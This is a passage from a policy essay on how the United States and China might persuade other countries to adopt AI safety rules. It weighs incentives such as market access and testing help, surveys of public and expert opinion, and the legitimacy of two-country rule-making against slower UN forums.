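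**Market access.** The EU already makes access to its market conditional on safety rules, as the ozone treaty's members did with trade in CFCs. This works on companies that want European customers, but it gives the EU little leverage over a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe. The law can cover such a model, but blocking downloads is much harder than stopping a shipment of refrigerators. The United States and China could set similar conditions, and a developer barred from all three markets would find it hard to pay for its next model.

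**Shared benefits.** Poorer countries have the strongest interest in money, training and computing power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to help them build infrastructure and skills, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The two leaders could contribute in return for safety commitments, but competition between them could undermine the bargain. If they jointly offer a country benefits worth 10 for adopting rules with drawbacks worth 6, the country gains 4 by accepting. If one of them also offers benefits worth 7 without conditions, and the country can take only one offer, it gains more by taking the 7 and not adopting the rules. The superpowers avoided much of this problem with nuclear technology because they controlled the fuel and mostly demanded the same thing in return.

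Offering defenders access to closed models for finding security flaws becomes a weaker incentive to accept the rules as open-weight models catch up. Hugging Face has already shown that a determined defender can manage without that access. Denying it to a country's hospitals would also be hard to justify if attackers then shut them down. The companies could more reasonably give every country basic protection and reserve early access for countries that accept the rules.

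Leaders can withhold early access to unreleased models, unlike guides they have already published. The Trump administration blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access for safety tests, then lifted the block on October 11, 2026. The episode shows that even a close ally with one of the best testing institutes depends on Washington's permission. But withholding access is a poor way to apply pressure, because American developers also lost a skilled tester that might have found dangerous flaws before release.

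The two leading states gain more by giving other countries free help with testing, because a country without evaluators can't enforce a testing rule. The signatories of the September call asked for countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. For a country such as Brazil, funding for staff to run the shared biological-weapons test could matter more than a threat to withhold chips.

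### Public and expert opinion

Surveys are more informative about what people in the leading countries want than about how followers would respond. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. On average, respondents weakly agreed that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. They also weakly agreed that it should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the race worse. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated.

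An American president could therefore have claimed public support for cooperation, competition or both. But the survey is more than eight years old and predates the chatbots through which most people know AI. It also doesn't show whether Kenyans or Germans would want their governments to join rules written by the United States and China.

Many scientists want an agreement that includes more than two countries. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents. Because the signatories were self-selected, we can't infer from the letter what most AI scientists think. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign, and has argued that the recent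 incidents were mostly engineering failures.

### Should two countries make the rules?

Guterres raised the main objection at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Uruguay similarly called for the "fair inclusion" of developing countries at the UN in February. It was speaking on behalf of China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries.

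Part of the objection is about fairness. Two rich powers might write rules for the dangers they fear most, such as cyberattacks on their own banks, and pay little attention to countries that can't afford computing power. A government with few advanced chips also has trouble telling a safety rule from an attempt to keep it behind. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology."

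Legitimacy also matters in practice because governments are less likely to enforce rules they had no part in making. Legitimacy matters for science too. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that a scientific body needs both independence and political legitimacy to keep its authority. Brazil might distrust even a technically excellent American and Chinese test if no Brazilian scientist had examined how the two countries chose the danger threshold.

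The usual reply is that broad forums are too slow. UN members called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue in September 2024, created them in August 2025, and appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The second dialogue will take place in New York on May 3–4, 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), its co-chairs are supposed to produce "common understandings" on priorities for a review in September 2027. If governments do agree on a list of priorities, it will have taken them about three years. The panel has moved faster than the diplomats, publishing a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on the Hugging Face attack in September.

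The slowness of a global deal doesn't by itself justify leaving the rules to two countries. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, agrees that a worldwide agreement would take years. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with large fines or prison sentences for executives. The two countries haven't been especially quick either, since they were still setting up their incident channel two months after agreeing to it.

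A medium-sized forum is another possibility. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, considers the G7 and G20 more focused than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The G7 excludes China, while the G20 includes China and the United States as well as the EU, India, Brazil and South Africa, but the poorest countries would still have little say in either. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Britain plans to put AI at the center of its G20 presidency in 2027.

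How much consent the two leaders need depends on what they are supplying. They can publish a safety test without asking anyone, because a country that dislikes it can ignore it. Denying chips to other countries, or stopping their developers from overtaking the leaders, puts a burden on people who never agreed to it. For rules like these, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a compromise between having two countries write them and having 190 do so. The superpowers wrote the treaty's first draft, and other countries then had ten months to win changes. Ten months is a long time in AI, but much less than the three years UN members will have spent agreeing on priorities.
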